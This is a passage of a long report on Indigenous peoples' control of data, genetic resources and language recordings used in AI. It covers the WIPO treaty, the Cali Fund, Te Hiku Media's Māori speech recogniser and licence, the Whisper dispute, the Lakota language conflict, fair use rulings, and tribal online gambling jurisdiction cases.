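The treaty needs 15 ratifications to take effect. Adams & Adams' *Uganda ratifies the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources* reports 45 signatures, but signing is only a first step. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*, a Dutch government record, dates Uganda's ratification to July 2025. When WIPO (2026) gave notice of Peru's ratification on 8 July 2026, the treaty was still short of 15. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* describes Indigenous delegates and African experts pressing governments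 for the remaining ratifications. WIPO (2026) listed Australia among the signatories in March, but not Canada or New Zealand. The United States has not signed either.

Even in force, the treaty would not regulate AI training, which involves no patent application. It might apply if a company later sought a patent on an invention that the model helped produce. The treaty counts an invention as "based on" traditional knowledge only if the knowledge was necessary to the invention and the invention depends on it. If a drug company trained a model on thousands of records of traditional medicine and the model suggested a compound from a particular bark, the company could truthfully say that it cannot tell which records led to the suggestion. Margo Bagley, a law professor at Emory University, raised a similar problem at an event that WHO (2026) helped organise in September, saying that AI could speed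 up drug discovery from traditional medicine while making knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace. The treaty commits its members to review it within four years of its taking effect, including for issues raised by new technologies.

### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund deals with money rather than disclosure. It was created under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. A company that collects a plant abroad may need permission and may have to share its profits. But scientists put the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes, which diplomats call digital sequence information, in free online databases. A company that downloads a sequence has usually had no such duty. The convention's members agreed on the fund in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024 and launched it in February 2025.

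According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), companies that use digital genetic sequences should contribute 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue to the fund. This applies to companies whose three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

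A hypothetical biotechnology company trains a model on public gene sequences to design enzymes. It has $300 million in assets, $400 million in revenue and $60 million in profit.

1. It exceeds all three thresholds, so the guideline applies.
2. On profit, it should pay 1% of $60 million, or $600,000. On revenue, it should pay 0.1% of $400 million, or $400,000.
3. Half of that, between $200,000 and $300,000, would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

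If a company with the same assets and revenue lost money, it would still exceed two thresholds. It would owe $400,000 on revenue but nothing on profit. This matters for AI companies because many have run at a loss while growing fast.

None of this is compulsory. Dwyer (2025) explained in *Revealed* that negotiators considered binding words such as "shall" but settled on "should". She estimated that the drug maker AstraZeneca could pay $54 million to $88 million a year under the guideline, and its rival GSK $41 million to $46 million. Emails she obtained show that British officials invited both companies to be early contributors, but neither committed.

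By 20 October 2026 the fund had received $7,085 from three small firms, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two other firms had pledged another $3,571. A 2024 study for the convention estimated that the fund could raise $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The first contributor, a British start-up called TierraViva AI, gave $1,000. Devex's *The problem with zombie funds* notes that the man who runs the company had worked on the research behind the fund, so the payment is weak evidence of what other AI companies will do.

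Drug makers argue that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how they use genetic data. GSK told British officials that it would prefer subscriptions to the databases, with larger companies paying more. Some companies also fear paying twice, once to the fund and again under a national law that doesn't recognise the fund's certificates. These complaints about the design are reasonable, but they hardly explain the figure of $7,085. A simpler explanation is that paying gives a company no advantage over competitors that don't pay. A consultancy's report for the British government, which Dwyer also obtained, found that a compulsory levy on profits would harm competition and innovation less than a flat fee or a subscription.

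The convention's members took up the fund again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major texts. The president's draft on the fund, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the same rates. It would allow payouts before the next conference in 2028, but only once the fund held $150 million. Even if AstraZeneca and GSK both paid at the top of Dwyer's ranges for a year, the fund would be about $16 million short. The draft reserves 90% of the Indigenous half for developing countries and 10% for developed ones. All the Indigenous peoples of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and other developed countries would share $20,000 to $30,000 of the enzyme company's contribution.

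The Cali Fund is more relevant to AI training than the WIPO treaty is. Lokmat Times reported at the fund's launch that the sectors that should contribute include technical services related to genetic sequences, "including artificial intelligence". A company that trains a protein-design model on public sequences is therefore the kind of user the negotiators had in mind. It is less clear whether the company's customers count as users, since a drug maker might query the finished model without ever opening a sequence database. The Yerevan draft includes a request for governments and Indigenous peoples to give their views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

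The fund does not cover songs, stories or language recordings. The convention also leaves out human genetic material, so a company that trained a model on the DNA of Havasupai or Navajo people would owe the fund nothing for it.

### New Zealand

New Zealand has gone furthest in describing Māori data as something the state must protect. Brown and colleagues explain that Māori regard their data as a taonga, a treasured possession that requires respect and active protection. The word has legal weight because the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi guarantees Māori authority over their taonga.

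The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates alleged breaches of the treaty, applied this reasoning to trade law in 2021. Māori claimants objected to the digital chapter of a Pacific trade agreement, which limits a government's power to stop data leaving the country or to require companies to store it locally. The Tribunal accepted that the way a government regulates data can affect the integrity of Māori knowledge, which is a taonga. It found that the Crown had breached the treaty by agreeing to these rules without adequately protecting Māori interests. But the Tribunal can generally only make recommendations, and the trade agreement stayed in force.

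In 2023 Māori data specialists published a Māori data governance model for the whole public service. It defines governance as collective authority over data about Māori people, culture and environments, from collection to disposal. A later framework on Māori algorithmic sovereignty applies similar principles to automated systems. Agencies can adopt either, but no regulator can punish them for ignoring it. Universities are further behind, and Brown and colleagues write that few policies uphold Indigenous rights to research data.

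New Zealand's binding rules are narrower. The Data and Statistics Act 2022 requires the government's chief statistician to recognise Māori interests in official data. The Privacy Commissioner's code on biometric systems, such as facial recognition, took effect in November 2025 and gave organisations already using them until August 2026 to comply. An organisation must weigh the cultural effects on Māori before it starts using such a system, and people can complain to the Commissioner if it doesn't. The code is enforceable against private companies, but it covers only faces, voices and other bodily data that a system uses to recognise or classify people.

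New Zealand's government chose not to write a general AI law. Its July 2025 AI strategy relied on existing statutes and encouraged businesses to adopt AI. In June 2025, the government announced that it would replace the traditional census with one built mainly from records that agencies already hold. More data about Māori will therefore be reused for purposes other than the one it was collected for, and Māori will depend more on a governance model that agencies do not have to follow.

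### Australia

In its Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data, published in May 2024, Australia's federal government asks agencies to work with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people on data about them, train staff, make their data systems more inclusive and tell communities what data the agencies hold. The last request addresses the problem that Brown and colleagues described in New Zealand's universities.

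The framework is an instruction within the public service, and the National Indigenous Australians Agency, a federal body, leads the work. A community cannot sue an agency for ignoring the framework, and the framework doesn't apply to private companies. Australia's Privacy Act does bind many companies, but it protects identifiable individuals and gives no rights to a people as a group.

Copyright may matter more. In October 2025 the government ruled out an exception that would have let AI developers copy protected works for training without permission. That helps Aboriginal authors and artists whose work is still in copyright, but does little for a centuries-old story or for a community whose recordings belong to the anthropologist who made them. In December 2025 the government also set aside its earlier proposal for mandatory AI safeguards and said it would rely on existing law.

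### Canada's data and AI policies

First Nations in Canada have more legal protection because courts enforce section 35 of the constitution and the two Declaration Acts, but most of their data rules are not enforceable in this way. In 2021 the federal government promised C$73.5 million towards a First Nations data governance strategy, under which First Nations would run their own regional data centres of expertise. Such funding builds the capacity to hold data, which the "possession" principle in OCAP requires, but it doesn't oblige federal departments to transfer any data to First Nations.

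Canada's main binding rule on government AI is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Federal departments must assess the impact of a system before they use it to make or support decisions about people, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, oversees compliance. The directive governs how departments use a system but does not regulate the company that trained it.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill covering private AI developers, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs, had complained that the government drafted it without consulting them. This is a straightforward objection under Article 19, and after the Court of Appeal's ruling in British Columbia, a government that again failed to consult would run a greater legal risk.

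### UN work on AI since 2025

The UN made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025, and its expert body on Indigenous rights prepared a study that year on Indigenous peoples' right to data. Turtle Talk's *UN Seeks Indigenous Input on Who Controls Food Knowledge* reported that the UN's independent expert on the right to food had asked Indigenous organisations for evidence on technology and food knowledge by October 2026. She will present her findings in March 2027. At the September event where Bagley spoke, James Love of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International presented draft papers for WHO on databases of traditional medicine. He proposed leaving the data with those who hold it and tailoring payments to each case, which is similar to what Tsosie has suggested for DNA.

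In 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a broader text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which governments should involve Indigenous peoples and respect their cultures. Like the Declaration, it is not binding, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

### Whether states keep the final say

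Critics object that all these instruments leave the final decision to a state, often the one whose authority the Indigenous people disputes. Under Article 46, nothing in the Declaration permits anyone to break up a country. The Yerevan draft on the Cali Fund reaffirms states' "sovereign rights" over natural resources. It would let Indigenous peoples receive money directly through institutions they choose, but only in line with national law, so a hostile government could insist on handling the payments.

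The wording of other texts at Yerevan supports the same conclusion. Power Shift Africa's *Biodiversity* recounts that some developed countries opposed naming Indigenous peoples and preferred "actors other than national governments". That phrase implies that Indigenous governments are not national governments, which a people that regards itself as a nation would dispute.

State control has defenders, especially in poorer countries. Ramakrishnan's *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (2024) describes India's late changes to the Cali decision as a victory that helped developing countries keep their rights over genetic resources. A government has more bargaining power with a multinational drug company than a village does. Removing states from the formula would not necessarily help either. Makowska and Curran (2026) calculated that if the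 fund distributed money according to where genetic data came from, nearly half would go to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African states.

Indigenous peoples have gained a firmer place in negotiations under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which now has a permanent body on Indigenous peoples and local communities. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announced that countries had agreed on the body's rules. Indigenous peoples can use their place on the body to shape proposals, but the member states still decide whether to adopt them.

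The best answer to the critics comes from British Columbia, where the government lost a court case based on a promise it had made voluntarily. But that answer is fragile, because a provincial legislature can narrow rights it created by statute, though it cannot repeal section 35. Soon after the ruling, Premier David Eby said his government would amend the Act.

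## Disputes over language recordings and speech models, from 2018

Neither the WIPO treaty nor the Cali Fund covers recordings of a language. Peoples who want to control such recordings have had to rely on contracts and copyright, or refuse to share them. The best-known dispute began in New Zealand, where a Māori radio station built its own speech software and later learned that an American company had trained a competing system on Māori speech from the web.

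### How Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a charity in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes. Since 1990 it has broadcast and archived interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. Its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), notes that 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so the charity put its archive online for them. It also wanted the interviews transcribed, but few people knew the language well enough to do it.

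A speech recogniser could do that work, but developers normally train one on recordings that somebody has already transcribed. In 2018 the station's staff avoided the problem by asking people to read prepared sentences aloud, which many learners can do even if they cannot transcribe an elder. They offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totalling 310 hours of speech.

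Te Hiku started from DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Training it involves four steps:

1. Software cuts each recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how strong the sound is at each pitch.
2. The model goes through the slices in order and gives each letter a probability of occurring at that moment.
3. The training software calculates how probable these guesses make the sentence that the volunteer actually read, allowing for any timing of the letters. Nobody therefore has to mark where each letter begins.
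4. It adjusts the model's numbers to make the right sentence more probable, then moves on to the next recording.

The first version had a word error rate of 14%, according to the summary of a talk Te Hiku gave at the University of Cambridge. That rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. By 2024 the station had increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The 27% is higher than the earlier 14%, probably because Te Hiku had switched to a harder test, with interviews in which people talk over each other.

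The average error rate can also hide a serious fault. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like "hakarongo". One new version of the recogniser made fewer errors overall but sometimes split such words into nonsense. Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release it. The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of added English speech, in which the "h" sound is normally spelled with an h. They fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of Māori from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that mixed the two languages.

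### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian (*kaitiaki*) of the recordings and not their owner. It wrote a Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship, and adapted it for each of its products. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which outside programs can use the recogniser. It has four clauses:

1. Guardianship of the interface stays with Te Hiku. Customers can use the software but get no say over it.
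2. Customers may not use it for certain purposes. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty.
3. Whoever submits data remains its guardian. Another tribe can transcribe its elders' recordings without giving them to Te Hiku.
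4. That guardian may let Te Hiku use the data to improve the service, if the customs attached to the data allow it.

Without the ban on building collections, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the recogniser and train its own model on the transcripts. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the station's transcription website, also bans using the site to build language models. The terms for its pronunciation app make Te Hiku Media the guardian of the recordings users share and allow it to train on them, but only for purposes that fit its values and help revive the language.

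Te Hiku does not release its data as open source because, it argues, large companies have the resources to benefit from free tools and most Indigenous people do not. Under the licence, any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from.

The licence is easiest to enforce against customers. Kukutai explains that anyone who wants access to the interface must sign a binding agreement, so Te Hiku could sue over a breach. The licence does not bind a company that never signs. Even with a signed agreement, a judge might struggle to decide whether a use fits Māori values. Te Hiku also says it will change the terms as it sees fit, which could discourage a business from building a product that relies on the licence. In 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that no other organisation had yet used the licence, although Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* names it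 as the default for cultural content developed with a government lab.

Te Hiku has also turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context. But companies can also approach individual speakers. ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* reports that an American translation firm asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, which Te Hiku's staff called "indigenous data theft".

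Refusing such offers makes it harder to get speech recognition onto phones. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a good recogniser on a website does much less for a language than one on everybody's phone. Jones accepts that Te Hiku will eventually have to work with large technology companies to get Māori onto phones. Te Hiku's language platform depends on a government grant that runs for seven years from 2020, according to a 2024 release published by RNZ.

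### Whisper and its Māori data

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser for dozens of languages. It had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours it classed as Māori. That was 0.2% of the total but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in ten days. OpenAI let anyone download the model but kept the training data private.

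Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded for Te Hiku in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They called a single model for many languages ground-breaking, and complained that journalists were too busy with image generators to examine it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted their main questions in a post of the same title: where OpenAI had found Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and release the result.

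OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the user mmitchell started a thread titled *Māori language governance & removal*, requesting that Whisper be retrained without Māori. The most detailed answer came from another user, who said that OpenAI had scraped the Māori audio from the web like the rest of the audio, and that only OpenAI could retrain the model because nobody else had the data.

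He suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts the language of a recording before transcribing it, so anyone running the model can set the probability of Māori to zero. That would stop their copy from transcribing Māori, but it would not remove what the model had learned or affect other copies. Retraining would not solve the problem either, since people who had already downloaded the old model could keep using it. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's technology chief, wrote in the thread that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was and how OpenAI had obtained it, and was not asking for the data itself.

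The question matters partly because the 1,381 hours may not all be Māori. OpenAI's paper *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that most of the material the company's software had sorted as Welsh speech with English translations was actually English. A similar mistake could have inflated the Māori figure. Te Hiku cannot check this or find out whether OpenAI copied its broadcasts.

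### Standing Rock and the Lakota Language Consortium

An organisation can also take control of language recordings that speakers willingly helped to make. The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit co-founded by Wilhelm Meya, started working with Lakota elders in 2005 on a dictionary and teaching materials. Most of what it gathered came from elders on the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, according to ICT's *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*. The Consortium claimed copyright in the finished materials, and tribal members who wanted copies had to buy them.

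One of the elders the Consortium recorded was the grandmother of Ray Taken Alive, a tribal member. After she died, he asked the Consortium's head linguist, Jan Ullrich, for the recordings. According to Taken Alive, Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. Taken Alive began posting his own lessons on Facebook, based on what his grandmother had taught him, and soon received a copyright infringement notice. Another Lakota learner wrote in the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty* about questioning the Consortium's copyright statement and being told that it was "standard" and that the Consortium would be glad to see people use its materials.

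On 3 May 2022 the tribal council voted to banish the Consortium, Meya and Ullrich from the reservation. Brewer (2022) reported in *Lakota elders helped a white man preserve their language*, an NBC News article, that at least three other tribes had raised concerns about Meya. They said he had broken agreements about recordings and historical records or had used the material without permission. Meya denied this, and a spokesman produced letters of support from five tribes and tribal schools. ICT reported that Standing Rock planned to sue for the materials.

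The Consortium has a reasonable case for charging something, because dictionaries are expensive to make and Newser's *Language Preservationist Banished by Sioux Elders* describes everyone as pleased with the result. But those costs do not explain why a grandson should need a grant to listen to recordings of his grandmother.

The banishment did not bring back what had already left the reservation, as with the Havasupai and Arizona State University, and it did not change who owned the copyright. Standing Rock still has a much stronger legal position against the Consortium than Te Hiku has against OpenAI. The Consortium worked with elders on the reservation for years, which is the kind of consensual relationship that *Montana* recognises, so a tribal court could plausibly hear a claim that the Consortium broke its promises. A claim under the Copyright Act would have to go to federal court.

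The tribe has also built a collection independent of the Consortium. DELAMAN's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Language and Culture Institute* describes an online hub of material that institutions around the country have returned in digital form, including writings from as early as the 1870s and sound recordings from the 1950s on.

### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright protects a particular recording or book, but it does not protect the language. The Consortium could stop Taken Alive from copying its textbook but not from teaching the same words. For the same reason, the tribe cannot use copyright to stop a company from building a model that speaks Lakota.

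Copyright law also usually favours whoever made the recording. A linguist who records an elder and edits the tape often holds the copyright in it, by law or because the elder signed a release. The elder may own the words of a story she made up, but a traditional story has no obvious author. If the linguist sells the rights, the tribe has no say unless a contract gives it one.

Copyright in the United States usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, while unpublished sound recordings from before 1972 stay protected until 2067. Once protection expires, anyone may copy the material, even if custom restricts a story to one clan or season. A community can therefore go decades without access to its own recordings, after which any AI company may use them.

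Copyright registration is also an obstacle. The owner of an American work must register it before suing, and can generally claim fixed damages without proving a loss only if the registration came before the infringement. Registering is much harder for a tribe with thousands of uncatalogued tapes than for a publisher with one dictionary.

### Fair use and scraped text

Even an owner with a registered copyright may lose to an AI company that relies on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. Three federal trial judges applied this test to AI training in 2025, and none of the cases involved Indigenous material:

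- In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a rival search tool. Ross appealed.
- In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
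- Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. He thought a flood of competing AI-written books could be such harm, and that training without permission would often be illegal.

Suppose a tribe puts a dictionary and 200 stories on a public website, and a company uses them to train a general chatbot. Alsup and Chhabria would probably both regard the company's purpose as very different from the tribe's, which favours the company. The dictionary's factual content also favours the company. The case would then depend largely on how the chatbot affects the market for the tribe's work. If the tribe sells a language course and the chatbot teaches the same lessons, its position is closer to Thomson Reuters'. If it gives the stories away to learners and refuses on principle to license them, it has few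 sales to lose. Alsup and Chhabria also declined to count lost fees for AI training as harm, though Bibas did count the potential market for AI training data. The test therefore gives the least protection to a tribe that objects to selling its language at all.

Alsup's distinction between buying books and pirating them is more useful to tribes. A tribe can put its archive behind a login and make users accept terms that ban training. A company that gets around the login has a weaker fair use defence and may also have broken a contract. *AI Reflections*, a post from the University of British Columbia, warns that bots are likely to scrape open-access material, so restricting access is safer than suing afterwards, though it also makes the archive harder for learners to use.

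Māori organisations face the same American test if the copying took place in the United States, because copyright law generally applies country by country.

### Who can decide for a language

The Lakota dispute shows how hard it is for one government to control a language that several nations share. Standing Rock banished the Consortium, while other tribes and tribal schools wrote in support of it. According to Humanities for All's *Standing Rock Lakota/Dakota Language Project*, Standing Rock has speakers of both Dakota and Lakota dialects because the creation of the reservation forced them into one area.

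Te Hiku claims guardianship of its recordings and tools but not of the Māori language, which partly solves the problem. Each tribe can do the same with its own archive. But Te Hiku collected speech from across New Zealand, and only the five northern tribes own the station. A tribe elsewhere whose members read sentences aloud for Te Hiku in 2018 has to trust its judgement about how to use the resulting model.

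Individual speakers may also want more openness than their leaders do. Te Hiku told its volunteers that they still owned their audio, so they could presumably give similar recordings to Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects voices for public datasets. In 2022 anyone could download those datasets for any purpose, though Mozilla was considering a licence closer to Te Hiku's. An American tribe could outlaw such donations by its members, but the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 bars tribal governments from abridging free speech. A member who objected would usually have to sue in tribal court.

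A sensible rule would depend on what the speaker records. Someone who reads out 50 prepared sentences gives away little besides her own voice, and a council has little reason to stop her. If she records a ceremony or a story that belongs to her clan, she gives away something that others also have a claim to. But a model trained on enough harmless sentences can also transcribe the ceremony.

### The case for wider use

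The strongest reason to use AI is that many languages have very few speakers left. Michael Running Wolf, who is Lakota and Cheyenne, co-founded First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), which builds speech recognisers to help communities reclaim their languages. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Through data governance, tribes protect "digital land" and build tribal economies* (2026), he told a conference in June 2026 that tribes could invest in AI or "let AI bypass Indian Country". He compared the present to 1998, just before the internet became big.

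Running Wolf opposes companies taking whatever data they find. He told Context that many communities refuse to work with certain large corporations, and he suggested a data cooperative that would pay communities and speed up research. He and Te Hiku both want speech tools and agree that communities should control their data. Te Hiku's success persuaded Running Wolf and his wife, Caroline, to attempt a speech recogniser for Makah, a Pacific Northwest language with about a dozen speakers in 2022.

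Speech recognition is much harder for Makah than for Māori. A single Makah word can combine many parts to express what takes a whole sentence in English. A recogniser that learned only whole words would constantly encounter unfamiliar ones, so it has to learn the parts instead. The usual measure of accuracy is also harsher on Makah, because one wrong part makes the entire word count as an error. Training data is harder to collect too, since a dozen speakers cannot match the 310 hours that Māori speakers recorded in ten days.

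Speech models for small languages can sometimes build on data from larger ones. A researcher in the Cook Islands, whose language is related to Māori, started from Te Hiku's data and reached about 70% accuracy with tens of hours of recordings. Synthetic speech requires even less data. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) describes a Māori voice that researchers Keegan and Eng built from under eight hours of good recordings, with software that can run offline. Its word error rate was 6.78%, and 68 fluent speakers took part in listening tests.

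These projects still rely on what others share openly. Te Hiku began with Mozilla's free software while declining to release its own data. Researchers at the University of Waikato kept their hardware and data on campus to work on language models for Māori, but their consumer equipment could only run or adapt existing models, not train one from scratch. A people that stores all its recordings locally may therefore still depend on a model that a distant company built from scraped text.

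### How well current models handle Indigenous languages

Speech models have generally done best in the languages with the most recordings. In OpenAI's 2022 paper, the second version of Whisper's largest model had a word error rate of 5.6% in Spanish, 34.2% in Welsh and 103.4% in Bengali on one public test. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words that nobody said. Newer systems are better, and IEEE Spectrum found in 2026 that ChatGPT writes fluent Māori. But it writes the standard form used in schools and on television, which leaves out much of what distinguishes one tribe's speech from another's. Gray and colleagues relay an account that ChatGPT was still inventing Navajo words in 2025.

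Poor tests can also lead developers to misjudge a speech model's quality. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech test whose sentences were translated from English Wikipedia. They found only four speakers, two with poor pronunciation, and sentences that followed English grammar. One translator had used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic.

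Te Hiku made its own test with 37 speakers, including four born before 1930 who learned Māori largely without English at home. As its recogniser got better at recognising these elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who trusted FLEURS would have concluded that the model was deteriorating.

Te Hiku's test also has weaknesses. It favours the dialect of the far north and draws on the station's own archive, which probably gives the station's model an advantage. Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect its community's sovereignty, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. *Time* magazine, quoted in NZ Herald, put the recogniser's accuracy at 92% and ranked it ahead of large technology companies' attempts.

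Bad training text is a growing problem for text models. In 2022 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues checked samples from 205 web-scraped collections, each covering one language or language pair. At least 15 contained no usable text, and the worst problems were in languages with little material online. Machine translation makes this worse because people can publish hundreds of translated pages in a language they do not speak. Developers then scrape those pages and train the next model on the mistakes. Errors that would have little effect among millions of good pages may make up much of the training data for a small language.

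People who did not speak Greenlandic, the Inuit language of Greenland, wrote most of the articles in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. In September 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the edition at the request of the volunteer who ran it, partly because AI tools had filled it with nonsense.

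## Court rulings from 2018 to 2026 on where an online service takes place

A tribe that wants to regulate a distant AI company usually has to show that the company is doing something on its land. The closest court rulings on that point concern online gambling, where the player may be on one side of a reservation boundary and the server on the other. Judges have generally held that the bet takes place where the player is. A California tribe lost its online bingo site in 2018 under that reasoning. By November 2026, other tribes had won court orders on the same reasoning against Kalshi, a New York company that takes sports bets from phones all over the country.

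### The Iipay Nation's online bingo

In November 2014 the Iipay Nation of Santa Ysabel, a small tribe in San Diego County, launched a website called Desert Rose Bingo. The games ran on servers on the tribe's reservation, but people could play for money from elsewhere in California. Under the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act (IGRA), a tribe can offer bingo on its own land without a compact, so the Iipay Nation argued that the bingo took place at the servers. It had designed the site to support this argument by having each customer formally appoint a tribal employee as a proxy, so that in theory the person playing was on the reservation.

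California and the federal government sued, and in *California v. Iipay Nation of Santa Ysabel* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers most of the western states, ruled against the tribe. The judges relied on the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) of 2006, which forbids a gambling business to accept payment for an online bet that is illegal either where the customer makes it or where the business receives it. Other laws determine which bets are illegal. California allows bingo only for charity, so the tribe could not lawfully take money from people playing at home in Los Angeles.

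The judges said a bet must be legal both where it is placed and where it is received. If it only had to be legal where it was received, anyone in the country could play illegal poker by connecting to a server in Las Vegas. The judges also rejected the tribe's account of where the gambling happened. They applied the Supreme Court's reading in *Bay Mills* that "gaming activity" means the gambling itself, and compared a customer's online bet to "gambling in the poker hall". The customers in this case were betting from outside Indian lands. The judges added that the tribe would have broken UIGEA even if all the gaming had taken place on the reservation.

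### Florida's agreement with the Seminole Tribe

The Seminole Tribe avoided much of this problem through a 2021 compact with Florida. The state let the tribe take sports bets by phone from people throughout Florida, and the two governments agreed to treat each bet as placed at the tribe's servers on its reservation. Florida was to receive at least $2.5 billion over the first five years. The Secretary of the Interior, Deb Haaland, did not act within the 45 days she had, so the compact took effect automatically.

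Two companies with gambling businesses in Florida sued Interior Secretary Deb Haaland. They argued that a compact can authorise gambling only on Indian lands, and that two governments cannot turn a bet placed in Miami into one placed on a reservation by agreeing to treat it that way. A federal trial judge ruled for them in November 2021 and struck down the whole compact. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *West Flagler Associates v. Haaland* (2023).

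The appeals judges agreed with the companies that a compact can authorise betting only on Indian lands, so this one could not make the bet in Miami legal. But they held that a tribe and a state may also use a compact to settle related matters, such as which of them regulates bets from elsewhere, and they read the clause about servers as doing only that. Florida law determined whether someone in Miami could lawfully bet. The legislature had passed a statute allowing such bets, but the court did not rule on whether the statute complied with Florida's constitution, which since 2018 has required voters to approve new casino gambling. Florida's Supreme Court rejected a challenge in March 2024 because the companies had used the wrong procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the federal case that June.

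The D.C. Circuit allowed a tribe and a state to put the tribe in charge of bets from outside its land, as long as the state makes those bets legal under its own law. It therefore did not hold that an online bet takes place at the server. The Interior Department added similar terms to its rules on compacts in 2024. Under one of them, a tribe may not take bets from players on another tribe's land without that tribe's consent, which prevents it from using its servers to override the other tribe's ban.

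### Kalshi's contracts and the first refusal

In the Kalshi cases, the users are on Indian lands and the company is not, the reverse of *Iipay*. Kalshi runs an exchange for "event contracts", which typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who pays 60 cents for "yes" on a football team gains 40 cents if the team wins and loses the 60 cents if it doesn't. Kalshi has offered sports contracts since January 2025, and also offers contracts on elections, inflation and the weather. It also sells its contracts through the trading app Robinhood.

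Kalshi's legal position depends on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and similar financial contracts. The CFTC approved Kalshi as an exchange in 2020. An approved exchange can list a new contract by certifying for itself that the contract is legal, as Kalshi did with its sports contracts. The CFTC can review such contracts, and its rules bar exchanges from listing ones that involve gambling, but by May 2026 it had not reviewed any of Kalshi's.

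Three California tribes sued Kalshi in 2025. Their witnesses had used the app on tribal land, and casino staff had seen customers betting on Kalshi inside the casino. On 10 November 2025, in *Blue Lake Rancheria v. Kalshi Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California refused to order the company to stop while the case continued.

The first was that no agreement covered Kalshi. One tribe had a compact. The other two, Blue Lake Rancheria and Chicken Ranch Rancheria, ran their casinos under rules the Secretary of the Interior writes when a state fails to negotiate properly. Corley treated these rules as equivalent to a compact. But in all three documents, the clause on internet gambling restricted only what "the Tribe" could offer. The tribes replied that the clause didn't need to ban outsiders, because IGRA already barred anyone else from running such games on their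 land. "Maybe," Corley wrote, but she would not read a ban on Kalshi into the clause.

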